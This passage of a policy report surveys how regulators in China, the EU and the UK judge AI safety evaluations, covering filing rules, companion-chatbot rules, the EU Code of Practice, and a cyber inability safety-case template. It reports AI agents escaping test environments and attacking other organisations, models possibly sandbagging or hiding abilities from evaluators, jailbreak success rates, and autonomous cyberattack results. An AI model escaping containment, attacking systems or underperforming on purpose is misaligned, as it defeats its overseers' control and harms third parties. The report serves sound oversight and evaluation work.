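The standard has even less on the catastrophic risks that concern Clymer and colleagues. In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but gave no test for these risks. The 2025 standard omits this instruction. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a biological weapon.

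### Review in practice

There is little public evidence on how officials judge a filing. The CAC's regular counts cover completed filings, so they do not show how many providers failed, gave up or had to repeat a test.

More is known about enforcement. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies, describes a business that added a filed model to its product and assumed it didn't need to do anything else. During an inspection, the local cyberspace office required it to complete the missing procedure. In April 2026 the central authorities began a campaign against misuse of AI applications, whose first targets included missing filings and registrations. Officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other products in the first phase, but some of these cases involved other violations.

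Local offices also have some discretion over which route applies. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) puts fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a company has trained further, on the full filing route. According to Mondaq, the published rules set no threshold for how much fine-tuning triggers a filing, so a company has to consider whether the model's abilities changed substantially and who controls it. If a retailer fine-tunes a filed model on 5,000 customer conversations, one office might ask for a filing and another might accept a registration. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often offices disagree in this way.

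Retesting is mainly the provider's job. The standard requires a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after "important" updates but does not define "important". An evaluator following the appendix checks for a record of each repeat assessment and does not have to rerun the test. Regulators could rerun it, since the standard is also a reference for them and for outside testers, but it is unclear how often they do. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

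Officials also intervene after a service launches. In June 2025, the Shanghai cyberspace office summoned the operators of companion chatbots, including the app Zhumengdao, because their virtual characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. China has since issued rules specifically for companion apps.

### A narrower class for AI companions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other bodies issued the new rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The first draft, the CAC's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered any public service that imitates human personality, thinking and communication and interacts with people emotionally, which might have included a cheerful customer-service chatbot.

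The final rules cover only services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research unless these involve such interaction. In an article submitted in February, 董 and 汪 (2026) of Xiamen University had argued for this kind of definition, which combines a general description with a list.

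The narrower class lets the regulator check for harms that the general tests would miss. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user every evening that his friends do not understand him. Each message might pass if judged on its own, but over six months the user may stop seeing his friends. The rules prohibit services from inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. Providers must also respond when a user seems suicidal, and may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

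The provider must assess the service before launch and again if new technology changes it significantly, if the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or if a risk to national security or the public interest emerges. The assessment covers how old users are, how long they use the service, how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations, and how it protects minors and the elderly.

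Provincial offices review the reports in writing every year. If a provider has not done an assessment, the CAC can order one and inspect the company on site. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before listing it. Fines start at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for providers that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one, and can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms people's lives or health.

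These expectations are more relevant to AI companions than a 90% score is, but they are less exact. According to Latham & Watkins, the assessment has required subjects but no pass marks, so two provincial offices could judge the same evidence differently, as two insurance examiners could. An evaluator would also need long conversations and records of real use, which are harder to collect and grade than individual answers.

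The new class adds to the general rules, so a companion service must still comply with the 2023 Measures. Its boundary has the same weakness as a product code for a medical chatbot, because people can treat a work assistant as a friend. The CAC has also drafted separate rules for digital humans, and the industry ministry has published a system of standards for humanoid robots, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

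## The EU's expectations for the most capable general-purpose models

In the European Union, the companies that build the most capable models write their own pass marks, whereas China's standard sets the same one for every chatbot. The AI Office decides whether the companies' pass marks are strict enough. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A code of practice sets out in some detail what companies should submit, but the AI Office has published much less about how its staff will judge the submissions.

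### Which models the duties cover

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Roughly, this means a risk of large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society that comes from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models.

Whether a model fits that description is open to dispute, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is initially 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) used in training, which at the time cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. The Commission may update the threshold, and a model below it can still qualify if it has an equivalent impact.

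A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters would therefore take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 16 trillion tokens and 10.2 × 10²⁴ on 17 trillion. Only the model trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, though the two would probably be about equally dangerous. The threshold settles most arguments about who is covered, but it measures the size of the training run rather than the model's capabilities.

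### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

Under Article 55 of the Act, every provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, offers one way to fulfil these duties, and signing it is voluntary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a group of independent experts, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

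In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. A company that hasn't signed must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the chapter states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could still find that a signatory that did everything in the Code had not complied.

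The Code is also a stopgap until there are technical standards. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the duties for general-purpose models began 12 months after the Act took effect, whereas standards take three years or more to write.

### What a provider submits

A signatory sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. The second is a Model Report, which explains why a particular model is safe enough to release.

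The framework must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company defines "risk tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the company's model has not yet reached. For example, a model might reach the first biological tier if it can explain published methods clearly, and the second if it can help untrained people carry them out. The company then describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached.

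These tiers are acceptance criteria that each developer writes for itself, as several companies were already doing in their frameworks. The chapter doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or a common score for any test. Two companies could define the second biological tier differently, and the AI Office would have to decide whether both definitions were "appropriate".

In the Model Report, the company justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. It also reports all relevant test results and explains how it ran and scored each test. It supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself.

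Five random samples will often miss a fault that affects only some of a model's attempts. If a software fault spoiled 10% of attempts and made the model look less capable than it is, five samples would include a spoiled attempt only about 41% of the time, while 50 samples would include one over 99% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more samples, but it would need to do so routinely to catch such faults.

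Suppose the company plans to release its model on 1 June. It must finish the framework at least two weeks earlier and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Model Report is due by the release date. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report with the main justification and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. So the AI Office may not see the full test results until the public has been using the model for three weeks. Neither document is a licence application, and the company doesn't have to wait for approval.

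The AI Office can check some of these expectations almost mechanically, while others depend on its judgement:

| Topic | What the AI Office can check | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company finished it two weeks before release | Whether the risk tiers and safety margins are "appropriate" |
| Model Report | It contains at least five random samples per evaluation | Whether the justification shows that the risk is acceptable |
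| Model evaluations | The testers could use the version with the fewest safeguards | Whether their methods were "state of the art" |
| Outside evaluators | One took part, or the company searched for one | Whether the evaluator was "adequately qualified" |
| Responsibility within the company | The executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products | Whether that executive has "appropriate" resources |
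| Incidents | The company reported a serious cyber breach within five days of learning of its model's role | Whether the report was detailed enough |

### What counts as a good evaluation

The chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). It also has rules on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do.

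These rules would help resolve some of the disagreements between the chatbot's two evaluators in the biological-weapons example. Under the chapter, testers have to test the model with tools and software that match those the company expects people to use with it, so the evaluator who included such software would be right.

The chapter also gives fine-tuning, which only one of the evaluators wanted, as an example of elicitation. It requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. If terrorists could fine-tune the model, testing only the released version isn't enough. The evaluators might still disagree about what terrorists could do, but they would be trying to answer the same question.

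The chapter gives less guidance on the threshold. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities. But one evaluator could accept a score of 45% as far enough below the danger level while another insisted on 20%, and both could cite the word "appropriate". The chapter also doesn't settle how far to trust fine-tuning to expose an ability that the model is hiding. The company must minimise the risk of a hidden ability with "at least state-of-the-art techniques", but the chapter doesn't name any that work.

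The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at the time. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the company uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer. An evaluator can learn from these definitions what kind of argument to expect from the company, but not which tests to demand.

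The vagueness is useful because a list of approved tests would go out of date. If researchers publish a better elicitation method in March, a company that releases a model in June may have to use it, even though nobody has amended the Code. But one evaluator might treat the new method as state of the art as soon as the paper appears, while another waits for someone to replicate it. The definition of best practice also gives the companies some influence over the standard the AI Office judges them by.

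Companies must record why they chose a particular method, and the AI Office can ask for that record. If the Office published some of its conclusions about those choices, the meaning of the EU's wording would gradually become clearer.

### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

A company can skip some of this work if its new model is no more dangerous than an older one, much as a medical device maker can rely on a predicate device. The company chooses a "safe reference model" and compares the new model with it, one risk at a time. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

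If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't need an outside evaluator for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of the Model Report.

The benchmark condition is less strict than it looks. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a new model that scores 62% might be no more capable than the old one or several points better. The company may also disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and it makes that judgement itself before the AI Office sees it.

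A company might try to use each new model as the reference for the next, so that many minor increases add up to a major one. The chapter probably prevents this, though not explicitly, because a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it can't serve as one.

A larger exception covers older models. Any model on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception matters less each year, since new flagship models are more capable than anything on sale then, but a company could still use the exception for a smaller and cheaper model.

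### Who may evaluate from outside

Unless a model is similarly safe, the company must bring in at least one qualified outside evaluator before release. If it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody, it may go without one, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators have often had too little access to test models thoroughly. The chapter entitles them to adequate access, information and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

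The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This can be hard to apply because the company usually pays the evaluator. For example, officials might disagree about whether an evaluator that earns 40% of its income from one developer is dependent on it or just an ordinary contractor.

In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on how to judge outside evaluators, and on 15 July it presented a proposal to participants from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the aim is to develop and communicate at least parts of a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested that the AI Office clarify the scoring system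 and its criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the result as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

This is closer to review guidance than most of the Code, because it concerns how officials will judge the evidence. With a published score for independence, a company could tell before hiring an evaluator whether the AI Office is likely to object. The score would not show whether the evaluator's tests were good.

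The scoring system covers only evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. For those experts, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

### Guidance on how the AI Office will judge

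The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is a binding regulation that sets the rules for the Commission's own experts. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights, and to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can require as much access as the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the Commission runs.

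The regulation sets out how the Commission gets access to a model and who may test it, so a company can tell what access to prepare. But it gives no criteria for which test results would satisfy the Commission.

The most detailed official advice covers a narrower subject, which is who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. In October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published a legal analysis of this question, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It includes a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarification, although that measure was already one of the clearest in the chapter in one respect, because it lists arrangements that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient. Under one of these arrangements, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research or product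 development.

It is easier to write a checklist for reviewing a company's organisation chart than for testing a model's biological-weapons risk. An official can see whether the head of research also supervises risk, and the answer won't change when someone finds a new jailbreak. The danger is that companies and officials will pay most attention to the parts of the Code that have checklists.

The AI Office has also advised companies privately. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the office's first requests for information came with guidelines on how to conduct an outside evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The guidelines may make the companies' evaluations more alike. It is unclear whether the Commission has published them, and if it hasn't, outsiders cannot use them to judge the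 AI Office's work.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released a public-domain template with headings for risk tiers, evaluation standards and the contents of a Model Report. If several companies used it, officials could find the same material in the same place in each report, as NRC reviewers can. But the AI Office is not bound to accept a report that follows the template.

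### What enforcement has produced

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

It used the mildest of these powers first, sending formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the first set, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some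 Chinese firms.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. In September, it was building its own secure test environments to do this and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The first serious dispute is about when the Act applies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office questioned both companies, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. Some argued that it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic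 e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

The Code covers more than the Act does under the lawyers' reading. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. Both companies have signed. But the AI Office enforces the Act, not the Code, so a court might find that a company violated the Code without violating the Act.

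Accounts of enforcement up to early December mention questions and investigations, but no fine, restriction or completed evaluation. Companies therefore have no decided case from which to learn how the AI Office interprets "appropriate", and no one can tell whether its officials interpret it consistently.

### How the Code stays current

In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office commits to reviewing the Code at least every two years. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may also arrange updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the Act, and it can issue guidance on particular concepts in the meantime. The Safety and Security chapter has no clause on its own revision.

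The Commission does not seem to have used the procedure. In September 2026 its page on the Code still presented the July 2025 text and mentioned no revision. The interpretation of the Code has developed more than its text, through the October checklist and a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

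The documents that companies submit are subject to much stricter revision requirements than the Code itself. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months and normally updates the Model Report for its most capable models every six months. It must update the report sooner if it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. The chapter's examples of such reasons include a serious incident involving a similar model and a material improvement in evaluation methods.

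That last trigger addresses tests that stop working. Suppose a company relied on fine-tuning to show that its model wasn't hiding an ability, and researchers then found a method that exposed abilities fine-tuning had missed. The company would have to consider whether its old result still stood. In the same situation, an American device maker with an accepted change control plan could keep using its old test. The trigger's weakness is that it relies on the company to notice the new method and decide that it matters.

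### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The AI Act treats "high-risk" systems separately. These include certain tools for biometrics and hiring, which the Act lists by use, and AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will now begin on 2 August 2028. The EU Council gave final approval to the postponement in the summer of 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026).

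Missing standards were one of the main causes of the delay. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and the Commission cited their absence when it proposed the delay in November 2025, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities and assessment bodies. It also proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, or on the two later dates at the latest. It is unclear how much each cause contributed, but the proposal suggests that the Commission did not consider the duties workable without more detailed criteria.

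The EU had faced the same shortage for general-purpose models and used the Code as a substitute, but it had no equivalent code for high-risk systems. The Code's vague terms allowed the duties for general-purpose models to begin on time but left much of their meaning for the AI Office to decide.

Some assessors are preparing before the standards and the deadline arrive. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and certifies products, launched a pilot assessment of high-risk biometric systems, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The pilot covers remote identification, emotion recognition and some systems that sort people into categories. It could cover a camera system that picks out faces in a railway station, but would not cover a phone that only checks whether its owner is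 holding it.

BSI follows the procedure in the Act, reviewing the technical documentation and the company's quality management system and, where relevant, examining what the model can do and the data behind it. But BSI is not yet a notified body (an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out the official assessment), so its review can help a company prepare but cannot provide the formal certification. The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess the same kinds of system, but DEKRA has not announced a designation either.

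A company that joins the pilot can find gaps in its documentation more than a year before the duties begin, and BSI's staff can practise on real systems. But without harmonised standards, BSI and DEKRA may each have to work out for themselves what the Act requires. If BSI accepted a face-recognition system's error rate for older people but DEKRA wanted a lower one, the company could not settle the disagreement by citing the Act. A later standard might prove either of them wrong, and the company would then have to repeat part of the work.

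## A UK template for arguing that a model cannot enable serious cyberattacks

Under the EU's Code, a developer must justify its claim that a model is safe enough to release, but the Code does not include a complete justification to work from. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* for a single danger, that a model might help people carry out cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then named the AI Safety Institute.

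Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument, which is meant to hold even if the model had no safeguards, because it is the simplest and best understood kind. Developers were already relying on this kind of argument, often implicitly, whenever they cited a model's poor results on tests of dangerous abilities. Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept and say it does not guarantee safety.

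### From the top claim to the test results

The argument starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence such as a test score. It also records its assumptions and any "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. A reviewer can start with the main claim and work down to the evidence.

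The reviewer first needs to know what kind of release the developer is planning. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot take it back, so the argument has to anticipate more future changes. The reviewer should also ask who decided how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that decision to someone outside the safety case, because it depends on the model's benefits as well as its dangers. They avoid a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet reliably check whether a model meets one.

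The developer then divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones that AI might make possible. It can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it commits to monitoring for them after release. It also attaches procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. A reviewer should ask who does the monitoring, what findings would lead them to revise the case, and who in the company can order a shutdown. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could spread before anyone notices it, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

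For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little knowledge of cybersecurity, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the model could give this person the skills of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that a model that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones.

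A reviewer should question that theory closely. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. AISI has also found that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail in an easy scenario and succeed in a harder one, so the reviewer should ask for results from several areas. The reviewer may also need a government agency's help to check the list, because some attack methods are secret.

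The developer next chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for real attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model searches a practice computer system for a hidden string of characters. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the string or doesn't. It is harder to show that failing the exercise means the model could not help with a real attack. Developers have an incentive to choose tasks their model does badly on, so the reviewer should ask who chose the tasks and whether an outsider checked the choice.

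The developer interprets the scores by comparing them with people's scores on the same tasks. Suppose apprentices solve 35% of a set of 40 tasks, and non-experts using the model solve 25%. The reviewer can't rule out that the model has raised the non-experts to the apprentices' level, because with only 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the non-experts' score runs from about 12% to 38%. Volunteers in an experiment may also try less hard than real attackers would.

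The template is ambiguous about which tools the apprentices may use. Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring people who rely only on internet search, but they define an apprentice as someone with access to commercial AI models. If the apprentices use the latest AI, their score will rise every year, so each new model will be able to do more without exceeding it. A reviewer who wants a fixed threshold should insist on a comparison with people who have no AI.

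Finally, the developer has to show that it tested the model properly. It can have people attempt the tasks with the model's help or let the model work alone. It may need to do both, because a skilled attacker could build the model into a program that achieves more than a chatbot does. Testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further changes barely improve the model's performance. The reviewer should read transcripts to see whether the model failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken tool, and compare the testers' methods with the best ones in public use. The reviewer should also consider whether the model might be underperforming on purpose, which Goemans and colleagues thought very unlikely for the models of 2024.

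The paper acknowledges that its template treats every claim as either true or false, and suggests assigning probabilities instead. If the conclusion depended on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%, so a reviewer could accept each claim and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### What the template lacks as review guidance

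Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for developers, but reviewers could use it too. Two reviewers would examine the same claims in the same order and could say exactly where they disagreed. For example, one might accept the tasks but doubt the comparison with apprentices. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, writing the argument out revealed many disagreements during feedback on the paper. Reviewers can also use the defeaters to decide where to look for weaknesses.

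A nuclear reviewer in the United States also has acceptance criteria, which the template lacks. AISI says that it did not consider what the thresholds should be. *Early lessons*, by AISI staff, describes a longer-term goal of deciding in advance which test results would exceed a threshold. Until someone does that, each reviewer has to decide how far below the apprentices the non-experts must score.

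The template also gives reviewers no procedure. They can draw questions from its claims and defeaters, but it does not specify how many transcripts to read, whether to rerun the tests, or what to do if the evidence for one claim is weak.

Developers do not have to use the template, and AISI has no power to make them. AISI is a government organisation for AI safety and security research, not a licensing authority like the NRC, and it invited organisations to try such templates on real systems. Its staff also wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

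AISI limits the template to systems with "low enough" capabilities. It expects confidence in the argument to fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more.

### The premise in 2026

In the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two years later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

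Those tasks test separate skills. To see whether a model could combine them, AISI built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take humans an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

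Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version probably was better, because it also completed a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation, but it concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Given these results, a reviewer could hardly accept that a non-expert using the model without safeguards would remain below the level of an apprentice.

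OpenAI went further with its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, making it the first OpenAI model at that level.

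A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working exploits for them. These targets were stronger than AISI's networks, but the assessment is the developer's own, and breaking into software is different from evading a security team that is looking for intruders.

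OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to do serious harm, so it justified the release by its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made five attempts would have about a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch what the refusals miss. A reviewer has to judge whether these safeguards are sufficient together, and the inability template was not designed for that. AISI began sketching other kinds of safety case in 2025, including one for safeguards against misuse.

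Astra's designation does not imply that weaker models can enable serious attacks. A small model that runs on a phone might fail every apprentice-level task, in which case its developer could still use the template. It is harder to say where the template stops being useful. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so that model also needed safeguards, but the company could still have argued that the model lacked Critical abilities.

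A developer can't show that a weaker model is safe just by pointing out that Astra is stronger. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, whereas anyone might be able to download the weaker model and remove its safeguards. The developer would still have to test what the model could do for an attacker with better tools and more computing power.

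### How quickly guidance could fall behind

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts take to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over two years, the length would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster rate.

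Suppose a regulator accepts inability arguments only for models that can't reliably complete 128-minute tasks. Suppose also that the best model can manage 16-minute tasks, which is AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate. That model's successors would reach the limit after three doublings, which would take 24 months at the slower rate or 14 at the faster one. By then, the regulator would need criteria for judging safeguards. If it reviewed its guidance every two years, as the EU plans to do with its Code, the review would come ten months late at the faster rate.

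The growth rate is uncertain. AISI found that leaving out any one model changed its estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or between 58-fold and 28-fold growth in two years. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, and it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

These figures describe performance on AISI's "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. It also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep scores comparable, so the scores understate what the models can do. AISI reported in a later post that raising such limits changes models' measured ability and how fast they appear to improve.

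Completing tasks 34 times as long does not make a model 34 times as dangerous, because the risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well the targets are defended. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that some sceptics have made a similar point about GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but did not cause a catastrophe when OpenAI released it. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the model is safe, because serious attacks may be rare or take time to prepare, but it is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of risk.

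By May 2026 the suite was also becoming too easy. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A reviewer could no longer use the suite to tell highly capable models apart. AISI responded by developing harder tests, including some with active defences.

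### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a safety case current after release. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues include one buffer for the improvement they expect from a year of better prompts and supporting software, and another for extra training. The developer must write a new safety case once the model exceeds these buffers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that established safety engineering already treats a safety case as a "through-life document", which engineers start during development and maintain until the system goes out of use.

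*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the claims in a safety case to live measurements. For the cyber template, a developer might link the claim that its model can't do apprentice-level tasks to a monthly test, and reopen the claim if the score rose too far. The paper also proposes a registry of approved versions, so that an overseer could trace what had changed. This would help a company whose supplier updates the underlying model without warning. The paper's example is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is a much easier case than a frontier model with dangerous cyber abilities.

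Checking everything continuously would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends checking things more often if they change quickly. Software could monitor a model's behaviour and settings continuously, while auditors might re-examine things that change more slowly once or twice a year.

The developer must also be obliged to act on what it finds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the company "may" test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress exceeds its safety buffer, so the company could choose to do neither. A revision trigger would replace "may" with "must" and specify how much progress requires action. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that developers justify how long a safety case will remain valid and explain what observed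 behaviour would invalidate it.

AISI's *Early lessons* suggests running new tests when, for example, a model exceeds the previous state of the art, new tools are added, or someone finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities. Testing only when a new product launches is not enough, because Mythos Preview went from three completed attacks to six under the same name.

These proposals and the 2026 results suggest which parts of guidance on cyber inability could stay fixed and which would need triggers:

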